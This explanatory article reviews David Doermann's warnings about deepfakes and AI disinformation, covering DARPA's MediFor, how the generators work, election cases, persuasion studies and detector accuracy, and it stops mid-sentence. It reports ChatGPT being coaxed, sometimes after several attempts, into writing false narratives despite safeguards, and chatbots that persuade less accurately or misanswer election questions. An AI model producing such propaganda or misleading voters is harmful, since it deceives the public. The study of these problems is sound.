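# David Doermann on AI-generated disinformation since 2019

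## Doermann's background and how forgery became easy

David Doermann is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York. Since 2019 he has warned Congress and the press that generative AI lets almost anyone make convincing forgeries. Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or video from a prompt or an example. Their best-known product is the deepfake, which is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Disinformation is false content that people spread to deceive. Misinformation is a wider term that also covers honest mistakes.

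Doermann earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 1993 and stayed for two decades, working mainly on software that reads scanned documents. He joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, in April 2014, according to the agency's profile, *Dr. David Doermann*. There he founded Media Forensics, or MediFor, a programme to detect manipulated images and video at scale. "That was the one program I started and pushed all the way through," he said in *Integrating Science with Service* (2018), a profile by UMIACS, his former institute at Maryland. In August 2018 he moved to the University at Buffalo, where he led the new AI institute until 2023 and went on to chair the computer science department.

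Doermann's fullest public statement is his testimony of 8 November 2023 to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired the session. The committee's transcript, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), lists three other witnesses: Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that certifies the origin of pictures; Sam Gregory, director of the human rights organisation WITNESS; and Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University.

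### The MediFor programme

Accounts differ on what the $150 million Doermann controlled at DARPA funded. Nick Langworthy, the congressman who introduced him at the hearing, credited him with $150 million of research in computer vision, human language and voice analytics. The University at Buffalo's press office, in *David Doermann*, calls it a "$150 million media forensics effort".

The budget supports Langworthy. DARPA put $17.0 million into MediFor in fiscal year 2016, according to *Tactical Technology* (2017), one of its annual budget books. The next edition lists $19.1 million for 2017 and $28.9 million for 2018, and the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020) lists $17.5 million for 2019 and $5.3 million for 2020. That makes about $88 million over five years, but only about $65 million for the years when Doermann was there. The rest of the $150 million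 presumably went to other work, including two programmes he inherited. UMIACS's *Doermann Joins DARPA as Program Manager* names them as RATS, which extracted speech from very noisy radio signals, and MADCAT, which gave soldiers text recognition and machine translation.

The funded MediFor programme dates from the autumn of 2015, though Doermann told Congress that DARPA began it in 2014. DARPA issued its call for proposals on 29 September 2015, according to HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), and the February 2015 edition of the agency's *Tactical Technology* has no MediFor line in the project that later funded it. Doermann was probably thinking of the year he arrived with the idea.

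The programme's original purpose was to help US officials tell which of the growing number of images and videos from terrorist organisations were real. It had little to do with elections or fake news. Doermann oversaw 13 organisations, each writing algorithms to test a different aspect of a picture. One algorithm checked whether the light fell consistently on the faces, and another checked whether the shadows pointed the same way. By mid-2018 the programme had more than 100 of these algorithms and could process tens of thousands of images, but Doermann wanted it to handle millions. The Congressional Research Service groups the checks by whether they compare pixels with neighbouring pixels, the scene with the laws of physics, or the content with other sources of information.

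Many of these checks are suited to catching forgers who edit genuine photographs. If a forger pastes a man into a crowd, for example, the man's shadow may fall the wrong way. DARPA expected its adversaries to get better at this kind of editing.

### What DARPA missed

Doermann's central claim in 2023 was that DARPA had prepared for better forgers but overlooked how much less data and expertise forgers would soon need. "The surprise we missed perhaps", he told the subcommittee, was that automated tools were becoming "more accessible and user friendly". He said anyone in the room could download open-source software and run it on an ordinary laptop.

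The distinction matters because it changes who the forgers are. A defence agency can plan against a handful of hostile states with skilled technicians much more easily than against everybody. Doermann gave the example, from that week's news, of students at a New Jersey high school who had used AI to make pornographic images of their classmates.

Documents from the time partly support this surprise. In May 2017, DARPA's plan for MediFor in the coming fiscal year was to counter new editing technologies and find manipulation in noisy or heavily compressed files. By February 2018, the plan for that same fiscal year also covered synthetic media from "generative adversarial techniques", the method behind many early deepfakes. Doermann told the Financial Times in 2019, "We knew it was coming, but not nearly this fast," as quoted in the University at Buffalo's *'Deepfake' videos to spread political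 misinformation* (2019).

Still, DARPA had not ignored cheap tools. The agency's programme page, DARPA's *Media Forensics*, attributes the problem to widely available, sophisticated editing applications and to automated manipulation algorithms. In July 2018, as he left the agency, Doermann was already talking about how easy it was becoming to create realistic images on a personal computer. So "missed" is a little strong for the programme as a whole, and his "perhaps" is well placed. The planners of 2015 seem to have underestimated how soon a forger would need neither an original photograph nor any skill at editing one.

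### Images and video

In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2023) gave particular credit for this progress to generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each is real. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, then adjusts the generator to raise the estimates for its fakes. Ideally, the discriminator ends up assigning every image a probability of one half, because the fakes are indistinguishable from the photographs.

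A basic GAN can produce very realistic results but gives its user little control. A GAN trained on faces produces faces, but the user cannot simply ask for a particular person in a particular place. Early deepfakes also took time and skill to make. In 2017, even swapping a face in a video required hours of work and technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*.

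Diffusion models, by contrast, learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the software adds random noise to real pictures step by step until only noise remains. At each step, the network estimates which part of the degraded picture is noise, and training reduces the error in that estimate. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until an image appears. If the training pictures have captions, the network's estimates also come to depend on the text, so a prompt describing a woman on a chair (the example in Optics & Photonics News (2025)) guides the process towards a picture of that scene.

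By the time of the hearing, Doermann's emphasis on GANs was out of date for the leading image generators. Testifying the same day, Gregory (2023), in *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS*, associated GANs with the original face swaps and described the newer diffusion models as more flexible and more responsive to users' requests. In February 2025, a researcher told Optics & Photonics News that diffusion models had largely overtaken GANs for generating images, and the magazine named Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion as the latest widely accessible tools. Doermann was right about where deepfakes came from, and omitting diffusion models doesn't weaken his argument, because a tool that takes instructions in plain English requires even less skill than the ones he described.

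Doermann's description of forgery on a laptop was fair in 2023 for still images and voices, but not yet for video. Gregory told the same subcommittee that most people still could not make a truly convincing face swap, or a realistic video of a complex scene, without significant resources or technical skill. Making the fake Tom Cruise clips that spread on TikTok in 2021, for example, involved two graphics processors at more than $5,700 each, a gifted impersonator, and a frame-by-frame check for unnatural eye movements.

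That barrier disappeared in late 2025, when OpenAI's Sora 2 app let anyone with a smartphone make a deepfake video (WBUR, 2025). TIME reported that the app was downloaded a million times in under five days, even though users needed an invitation. Doermann's claim about easy access therefore came true for video roughly two years after he made it, though partly by another route. Sora's users sent requests to a company's servers instead of running open-source software on their own machines. A company can refuse a request or mark the output, but nobody can do that for a program already on someone's laptop. In July 2026 Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools to detect deepfakes, said that they were now evading some of his tools, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

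### Voices

Voice cloning, the production of new speech in a particular person's voice, usually goes through several stages. Software first converts a recording of the person into a numerical description, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that captures such things as pitch, timbre and accent, whatever the words happen to be. A second model takes this list together with a new text and works out how that speaker would pronounce it, typically as a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A third model turns the chart into a sound wave that a loudspeaker can play. (Some models for this last stage are themselves GANs, so the technology that Doermann named has not disappeared.)

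The method needs little audio from the victim because the models have already trained on many hours of speech from many people. They have learned how human voices vary and how a sentence generally sounds, so the new recording only has to show how the victim's voice differs from others.

Gregory told Congress that one minute of audio was enough to fake a voice, but his written testimony is inconsistent. In one passage he lists cloning from "a few seconds" of sound among the capabilities already widely available. In another he says that cloning currently requires a minute, and that research then under way at Microsoft would probably reduce this to a few seconds. The safest reading is that a minute was enough for ordinary consumer tools in 2023, and that a few seconds was enough for some systems, with less certain quality.

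Those numbers are best taken as an upper limit for 2026, since nothing suggests that the requirement has grown. Recent work has turned to why cloned voices persuade people. The University of Cincinnati's *How scammers can persuade you with AI* reports that Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, found that people lower their guard when a speaker sounds familiar. It gives no figure for how long a recording a scammer needs. Hyun advises families to agree on a code word. Telephone calls suit forgers because the listener has no face to check, so whoever imitated Joe Biden in the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 needed only his voice.

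Live impersonation is harder, because the software must keep up with a conversation. One method skips written text and converts the caller's speech directly, keeping the words and timing but replacing the characteristics of the voice. In 2023, Doermann mentioned the visual counterpart, "real-time puppeteering", in which one person's movements control another person's talking head. In WPTV's *As AI improves, real-time deepfakes pose growing risks* (2026), Siwei Lyu, who directs the Buffalo institute that Doermann first led, said that apps on the internet could now impersonate someone live in an online meeting, and that a single picture of a face might be enough to animate a whole person. He said that asking the other person to pass a hand in front of their face could still expose some fakes, but he expected developers to fix that weakness.

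### Text

Doermann has said much less about text. His one substantial comment came when Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what he would fund if he were back at DARPA. Doermann answered that large language models, which are trained to predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, had become "completely unexplainable". He said people assumed their output was right, even though the systems could not explain why they had reached a decision. He wanted basic research on trust and safety, and noted that DARPA was already looking at the problem. The February 2015 budget book, which has no line for MediFor, already set aside $12.7 million for a programme to make AI systems give the reasons behind their outputs.

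He also told Connolly that "we cannot converse with these systems". This is hard to take literally a year after the release of ChatGPT, but the complaint holds if he meant that we cannot rely on a chatbot to explain its answers. A chatbot will produce reasons when asked, but it generates them the same way as the answer, by predicting likely text, and they need not match the computation that produced the answer.

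This is a worry about misplaced trust. Someone who asks an honest question, gets a confident error and passes it on spreads misinformation without intending to deceive. At the hearing, Doermann did not connect language models with the separate fear that propagandists will produce falsehoods in bulk. He did not name ChatGPT or any image generator, either in his written statement or before the subcommittee, and there seems to be no public comment in which he does. The list of press coverage on his University at Buffalo page stops in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

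The best-known early test of mass-produced falsehood came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims. In January 2023, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, sampled 100 of the database's 1,131 false narratives and tried to get ChatGPT to write up each one. They chose claims published before 2022 because the model's training data largely ended in 2021. Many of the prompts asked for a particular voice or format, such as a column in the style of a named conspiracy theorist or an article for a Russian state outlet.

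ChatGPT produced the false narrative for 80 of the 100. Some of the results were detailed news articles or television scripts, and some cited scientific studies that the analysts could not find. The safeguards sometimes worked. The model declined to argue that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and explained that the theory was false, and certain other myths took up to five attempts to produce. Its warnings typically came after several paragraphs of falsehood, and a propagandist could delete them.

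The trial by Brewster and colleagues showed that, by early 2023, a person with no technical skill could get fluent propaganda on most of the topics tried, at almost no cost. It did not test whether anyone would read or believe the propaganda. The researchers said they set out to imitate a bad actor, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would have met a falsehood, and it has little bearing on Doermann's worry about misplaced trust. The figure also describes one chatbot in one month. Newer models have long since replaced that version, so the figure cannot serve as an estimate for the chatbots of late 2026.

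## Elections and public trust

The University at Buffalo publicized Doermann's warning about elections in its own words. On 7 June 2019, six days before he testified to the House Intelligence Committee, its press office announced that he considered deepfakes capable of disrupting the 2020 election. The announcement, University at Buffalo's *AI expert David Doermann to testify Thursday before Congress on deepfakes* (2019), quotes him directly only on the more general point that the technology was an "increasingly serious national security threat". A month after the hearing, University at Buffalo's *AI expert David Doermann tells Congress 'deepfakes' threaten elections* (2019) reported that he told the committee deepfakes could influence upcoming elections.

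Doermann makes no such remark in his written statement or in the transcript of the House Intelligence Committee hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Other people at the hearing raised the election scenarios. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, imagined a hostile state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe. Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute worried about a false report on election day that voting systems had broken down. The press office may have been drawing on conversations with Doermann, so the warning is probably a fair account of his view, but there is less to it than the headline suggests.

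Doermann told the committee that while planning MediFor he had lost sleep over adversaries who could fabricate "entire events with minimal effort". They would release pictures of the same scene from different angles, video apparently from several phones, and matching written reports, which could provoke unrest or retaliation before anyone had disproved them. Later in the hearing he told Schiff that people faced with a convincing video would need other sources to confirm that the event had really happened. A wholly invented event is dangerous because its creators can fabricate that confirmation too.

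### What happened in 2020

No invented event on that scale is known from the 2020 campaign, and there were few deepfakes of any kind. In October 2020, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* found one notable exception, a clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which Donald Trump had tweeted. TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable* describes another doctored video, which appeared to show Biden asleep during a television interview. Someone had put his face over the singer Harry Belafonte's in footage from 2011, and a White House official shared the video. It isn't clear whether the forger used AI.

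The manipulated video that most worried Congress in 2019 was made without AI. Someone slowed down real footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed to slur her words, and the video drew millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. People in the field call such a video a cheapfake. Hany Farid, who compared deepfakes to a bazooka and simple video editing to a slingshot, told NPR that the simple editing was working.

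A second explanation for the quiet was that usable political deepfakes were still hard to make. This is in tension with Doermann's testimony to the committee that a high school student with a gaming computer could train deepfake software overnight. Sixteen months later Matt Turek, who headed DARPA's work on detecting manipulated media, told NPR that nobody could yet download an app, type in a script and make a chosen person say it. Both statements can be true, since training a face swap overnight is not the same as producing a usable political forgery, but Turek's was the better guide to the 2020 campaign.

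By then Doermann had moved to a narrower prediction. Other experts expected journalists and campaigns to debunk fakes of national candidates quickly. He thought the substantial damage could come in local races, because the first people the technology hurt were private individuals whose spouses or partners wanted revenge. A candidate for a county office has no press corps to check a recording. This claim is more plausible than the one in the 2019 headline but harder to test, because fakes go unreported in places where nobody is there to debunk them.

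### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented election deepfake in the United States appeared in January 2024. Doermann seems not to have commented on it publicly, but it is relevant to several of his earlier statements.

On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey" and said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November.

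The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the scheme from emails, subpoenaed records and an interview with the man responsible, Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience. Kramer wrote the script and chose "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. At 8.57 on the Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) identifies the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions at 10.13.

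Kramer wanted a local telephone number because people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer it. He looked through federal campaign filings until he found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. The calls displayed her number without her knowledge.

By 7.12 on Sunday evening a telemarketing company had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer had asked for about 25,000, and later told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats. The FCC's figure of 9,581 is the most reliable, but it includes any calls that went to answering machines, and nobody knows how many people listened to the whole message.

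The reported costs differ mostly because they cover different things. According to Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, Carpenter said the audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on his son's behalf. Kramer estimated that he had spent about $500 in total, presumably including the calls. If so, making the audio was the smallest expense, and most of the money went on the calls.

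Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and boasted of getting $5 million worth of news coverage for $500. There are reasons to doubt this motive. His firm had received about $269,000 from the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden in the primary, according to CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'* (2024). The Phillips campaign denied any part in the call and cut ties with him. Sullivan thought Kramer had invented the motive to cover his tracks after NBC News exposed him.

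In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID. The fine was based on a 2009 law against disguising a caller's number, which would have applied equally to a human impressionist. According to Georgetown University's Free Speech Project, the commission also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls; Lingo settled for $1 million. State prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. On 13 June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all counts, even though he admitted arranging the calls (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

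The episode supports Doermann's claim about access as far as a single case can, since a magician was able to imitate the president in a morning. It also fits the 2020 expectation that fakes of national figures would not last long. The White House confirmed that the recording was fake on the Monday, before the polls opened, and the state attorney general announced an investigation the same day. Biden won comfortably as a write-in candidate. There is no evidence that the call changed the result, though it may have kept some voters at home.

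There is less evidence for Doermann's prediction about local races. Spencer Overton, who testified beside him in 2023, mentioned a deepfake that spread just before Chicago's mayoral election and made a candidate seem to treat police killings of civilians as normal. "That candidate lost," Overton told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. But the candidate, Paul Vallas, finished first in the round of voting right after the video and lost the run-off five weeks later, so his defeat is poor evidence that the deepfake worked.

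### Fakes, believers and votes in 2024

One robocall is little evidence of how deepfakes affected an election year in which much of the world voted. Judging whether they disrupted it requires knowing how many circulated, how many people they deceived and whether those people then voted differently. The evidence is weaker for the second question than for the first, and weakest for the third.

The most useful count of election deepfakes in circulation comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They sorted the cases by whether the maker meant to deceive, and for the deceptive ones they estimated what similar material would have cost without AI.

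In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 included four financial scams that only used politicians' faces. In each deceptive case, an actor or photo editor could have produced something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

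Cheapfakes were far more common than AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, that found seven cheapfakes for every AI fake in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. Cheapfakes can require very little technology. In India, somebody cut the "not" from opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win.

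The two researchers acknowledge that these figures leave out deepfakes nobody noticed. Good forgeries are less likely to be noticed than bad ones. Still, a fake that swung a national election would have needed a large audience, and it is hard to see how it could have reached one without a fact-checker noticing. A German Marshall Fund list covering a slightly longer period has 133 entries.

The cost comparison only partly weakens Doermann's case. He argued that forgery no longer requires skill or contacts. Without AI, a teenager with a grudge would still need a few hundred dollars and a willing voice actor, which is a barrier. But Kapoor and Narayanan are surely right that the saving is trivial for political campaigns, which already have money and staff.

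Kapoor and Narayanan explain the small number by arguing that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People look for stories that suit what they already think and care little how well they are made, so a crude fake serves partisans as well as a sophisticated one, and opponents will reject both. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had made a similar case before the election year began, in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They responded to three common fears, that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more closely tailored to its targets. They argued that the supply already exceeded what people had time or appetite for, that propagandists could already make falsehoods look respectable, and that there was little evidence that tailoring was very effective.

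*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. Its researchers found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because a hidden forgery could lead to legal action or ruin their reputations. An Indian maker of political memes said in a Michigan Public report (2024) that there were few deepfakes in his country's election "because everybody's afraid of legal notices". Deepfakes should remain rare if partisans simply don't need them, but may not if fear of punishment was what limited their use in 2024. That fear would not have deterred a foreign intelligence service.

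There is much less to report about effects on belief and votes. The 78 cases include no measure of how many viewers each one fooled. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the New Hampshire call could only work on someone who believed the president was calling to ask them not to vote. They knew of no country where AI misinformation had had the effect people feared. This is only an absence of evidence, but after dozens of elections it is some reason to doubt that the feared effect occurred.

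### Chatbots that change minds

The strongest evidence that AI can move voters comes from experiments that involved no forgery. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued openly for one candidate, and asked them before and after how they felt about the candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part in the run-up to the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. Political advertisements usually move voters much less.

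In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes such a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the right instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, much as Simon and colleagues would have expected. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

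These results count against the view that AI makes no difference to politics, but less so against the view that deepfakes made little difference in 2024. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do the same. The experiments also measured opinions and intentions, not actual votes. The results give Doermann little support either, since his warnings concern false recordings and he has said very little about text. If the danger to elections turns out to be fluent argument from chatbots that voters know are chatbots, he focused on the wrong threat, as did most other people in 2019.

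### The 2026 midterms

By the campaign for the November 2026 midterms, American parties were making deepfakes under their own names. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter about the government shutdown, but no camera had recorded him, so the committee generated the footage. The video carried a small notice that it was made with AI. It is hard to classify as genuine or fake because the quotation was real and the AI was disclosed, but the smirking delivery was invented. It also fits the pattern in *Generative Propaganda* of creators who protect themselves by not hiding their use of AI. It is not yet known whether advertisements like this one changed any votes in 2026.

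Chatbots can also mislead voters without a propagandist, as was already clear in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that chatbots often answered election questions incorrectly, and that people relied on them too much because nobody had made their limitations clear. Late in that year's US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering such questions, but Perplexity, a competitor that said its product was highly accurate, continued to answer them.

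Wrong answers of this kind are not meant to deceive, but a voter who turns up on the wrong day because of one still loses their vote. These errors support Doermann's 2023 complaint about misplaced trust in language models more than they support anything he said about deepfakes.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

Doermann argues more broadly that forgeries do harm even when they don't fool anyone. In his 2023 statement, he said that people lose trust in the media as real and manipulated content become harder to tell apart, and that once trust is gone, "the public does not know what to believe". He added that this confusion allows more misinformation to spread.

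Doermann had put this more sharply to Congress in 2019, writing that there would be "a serious threat to democracy" if anyone could dismiss any recording as false and the public believed them until someone proved it genuine. Danielle Citron, a law professor who testified alongside him, and her co-author Bobby Chesney had named this problem the liar's dividend. The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it becomes for a politician caught on tape to claim that the tape is fake. Doermann did not use the term, but Citron and Schiff did, as did Nancy Mace and Mounir Ibrahim at the 2023 hearing.

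Their examples suggest that liars could effectively deny real evidence before deepfakes. Citron pointed to Trump's denials about the *Access Hollywood* tape. Ibrahim, a former diplomat, had watched protesters in Damascus risk their lives to film violence at the start of the Arab Spring, and later saw governments at the United Nations dismiss similar pictures from war zones as fake. Mace's "classic case" was Hunter Biden's laptop, which many people had wrongly attributed to Russian disinformation. None of these denials depended on generative AI, although it presumably makes such denials easier to believe.

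In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The response either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to rally behind the politician.

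When participants had only read about the scandal, both kinds of denial won back more support than an apology or silence. The denials largely failed when participants had seen video of it. The researchers also found that false claims of misinformation did not lower people's general trust in the media.

This supports only part of Doermann's argument. Politicians can benefit from calling true stories false, so the incentive he feared in 2019 is real. But people kept believing video, the evidence deepfakes should have discredited first, and the wider collapse of trust did not follow, at least after a single exposure in a survey. An experiment of this kind would not detect a slow loss of confidence over years.

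Doermann's descriptions of the public also differ. In 2019 he complained of people who "in many cases no longer care" and who kept sharing false material after others had thoroughly discredited it. In 2023 he described people who want the truth and can no longer find it. The 2019 complaint is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand. It also fits the slowed-down Pelosi video and the edited Gandhi speech better than the 2023 description does, because someone who shares a fake that flatters their side for that reason isn't confused about what to believe.

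The result for video is the one most likely to be out of date. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran their experiments when most people had good reason to think that a convincing video was hard to fake. That changed in late 2025, when Sora 2 let people forge videos on ordinary phones, and a politician who blames AI for an embarrassing clip now has a much more plausible excuse.

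## Why he says detection is not enough

A reliable detector would address most of these worries by exposing fakes and clearing genuine recordings. Doermann founded MediFor to build such detectors, but in November 2023 he told a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that "detection and trying to pull this stuff down is no longer a solution". He told Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, that detectors made too many mistakes, that forgers learned to hide whatever each new detector looked for, and that even a nearly perfect detector would raise too many false alarms on a large platform.

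*Fake babies, real horror* (2023), an Associated Press article republished by WHYY about faked pictures of the war in Gaza, quotes Doermann in almost the same words that month. It also mentions the hearing, so the quotation probably comes from there and isn't separate evidence. The article has "the solution" where the transcript has "a solution". The milder version fits the rest of his testimony better, since he also asked for more research and wanted technology companies to keep detecting fakes.

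### How accurate detectors are

When Burlison asked whether software could tell if a video was a deepfake, Doermann replied, "Not reliably enough," and put the figure at "85 percent maybe". He named no detector, type of file or benchmark (a standard set of test items), and the figure means little without them. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) points out that benchmark scores keep rising while detectors are not getting better at catching the deepfakes that matter.

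The best check on his figure is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Much of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service for journalists and fact-checkers. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI, and discarded anything they couldn't settle.

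The researchers scored detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so a perfect detector that lost half its score would be no better than guessing. Open-source detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1 on their original tests, but on the new material their average score fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. The individual results in the paper imply a smaller fall for video, of about 41 per cent.

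Commercial detectors did better. Of the 22 that Chandra and colleagues tested, the best were right 78 per cent of the time on video, 82 per cent on images and 89 per cent on audio. Doermann's 85 per cent was therefore a good estimate for the best products of the following year, but much too high for the free ones. The audio result is probably too high, because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. But people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than a typical day's uploads.

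An average can also hide uneven performance. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were about 7 per cent less accurate on languages other than English. Spencer Overton told the 2023 hearing that early studies had found higher error rates for videos of people of colour.

Newer tests of research detectors are no more encouraging. von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran twelve image detectors on NTIRE 2026, a benchmark that combines pictures from 42 generators with 36 kinds of alteration, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). The best AUC was 0.624, and five detectors did worse than guessing. Almost all the detectors had scored at least 0.94 in the papers that introduced them. The study tested the detectors as published and included no commercial products, so it is better evidence of how quickly a detector goes out of date without updates than of what the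 best product could do in 2026.

Detectors seem to do at least as badly on video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fakes from nine recent generators. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine videos, the detectors caught an average of 2.8 to 7.5 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator.

### Forgers who adapt

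Doermann told Burlison that whenever researchers release a detector, adversaries "can use AI to cover up that trace evidence". GAN training depends on the same contest between generation and detection.

Most of the benchmark evidence shows that detectors fail on new fakes even when nobody is trying to beat them. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, two of the video detectors were about 21 per cent less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models. The companies behind those models were presumably trying to make better video, and better video contains fewer of the flaws that older detectors look for.

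Detectors can also be fooled on purpose, at least in laboratories. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which small changes to a file defeated detectors that otherwise performed well. Chandra and colleagues gave only verified researchers access to their collection, in case forgers used it for practice.

Retraining detectors helps, but it does little for the first victims of a new method, because it needs examples that somebody has already caught and labelled. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes a system that keeps updating detectors, as antivirus companies update their software. Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60 per cent of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best reached 86 per cent accuracy on audio and 75 per cent on video, close to the commercial products. The gap on diffusion video shrank from 21 per cent to about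 5. Image detectors improved much less, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from.

Hany Farid's remarks in 2026 carry some weight because his company, GetReal, sells deepfake detection. He admitted that fakes were evading his own tools, and in July he said he no longer trusted his own eyes, Iowa Public Radio reported. According to a New York Times profile in June, summarised in PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), he had begun to fail his own tests and said, "I feel like I'm going blind."

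That makes advice to look closely less useful. The Associated Press article told readers in 2023 to watch for oddly curling fingers. In his written testimony that month, Gregory had already called such clues temporary failings of the technology and said it was unreasonable to expect the public to spot fakes.

According to PYMNTS, Farid told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his forensic abilities, but that each investigation took time and the half-life of a typical social media post was under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said. A correct verdict can therefore arrive too late to matter, a problem Doermann did not raise with Burlison. Farid's remarks don't show how often his tools fail or whether forgers try to beat them.

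He is more hopeful about live calls. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he said that someone faking a video call has to do it in real time, while the detector can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. Someone making a fake file can work on it all day before releasing it.

### The false-alarm problem

Doermann's remaining argument applies even to excellent detectors. He told Burlison that even if an algorithm "works at 99.9 percent", the major platforms carry so much material that the false alarms would be "almost prohibitive". He gave no calculation, but one is easy to do.

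Suppose a platform receives one billion uploads, one in 10,000 is fake, and the detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time on both fake and genuine items. The detector catches 99,900 of the 100,000 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 999,900 genuine uploads, about ten for every fake caught. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are fake, is about 9 per cent.

At Doermann's figure of 85 per cent, the detector catches 85,000 fakes and raises about 150 million false alarms. Precision falls to about 0.06 per cent, meaning that roughly one in 1,800 flagged items is actually fake.

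The result depends heavily on how common fakes are, and the one in 10,000 is only an assumption. Keeping everything else the same gives the following:

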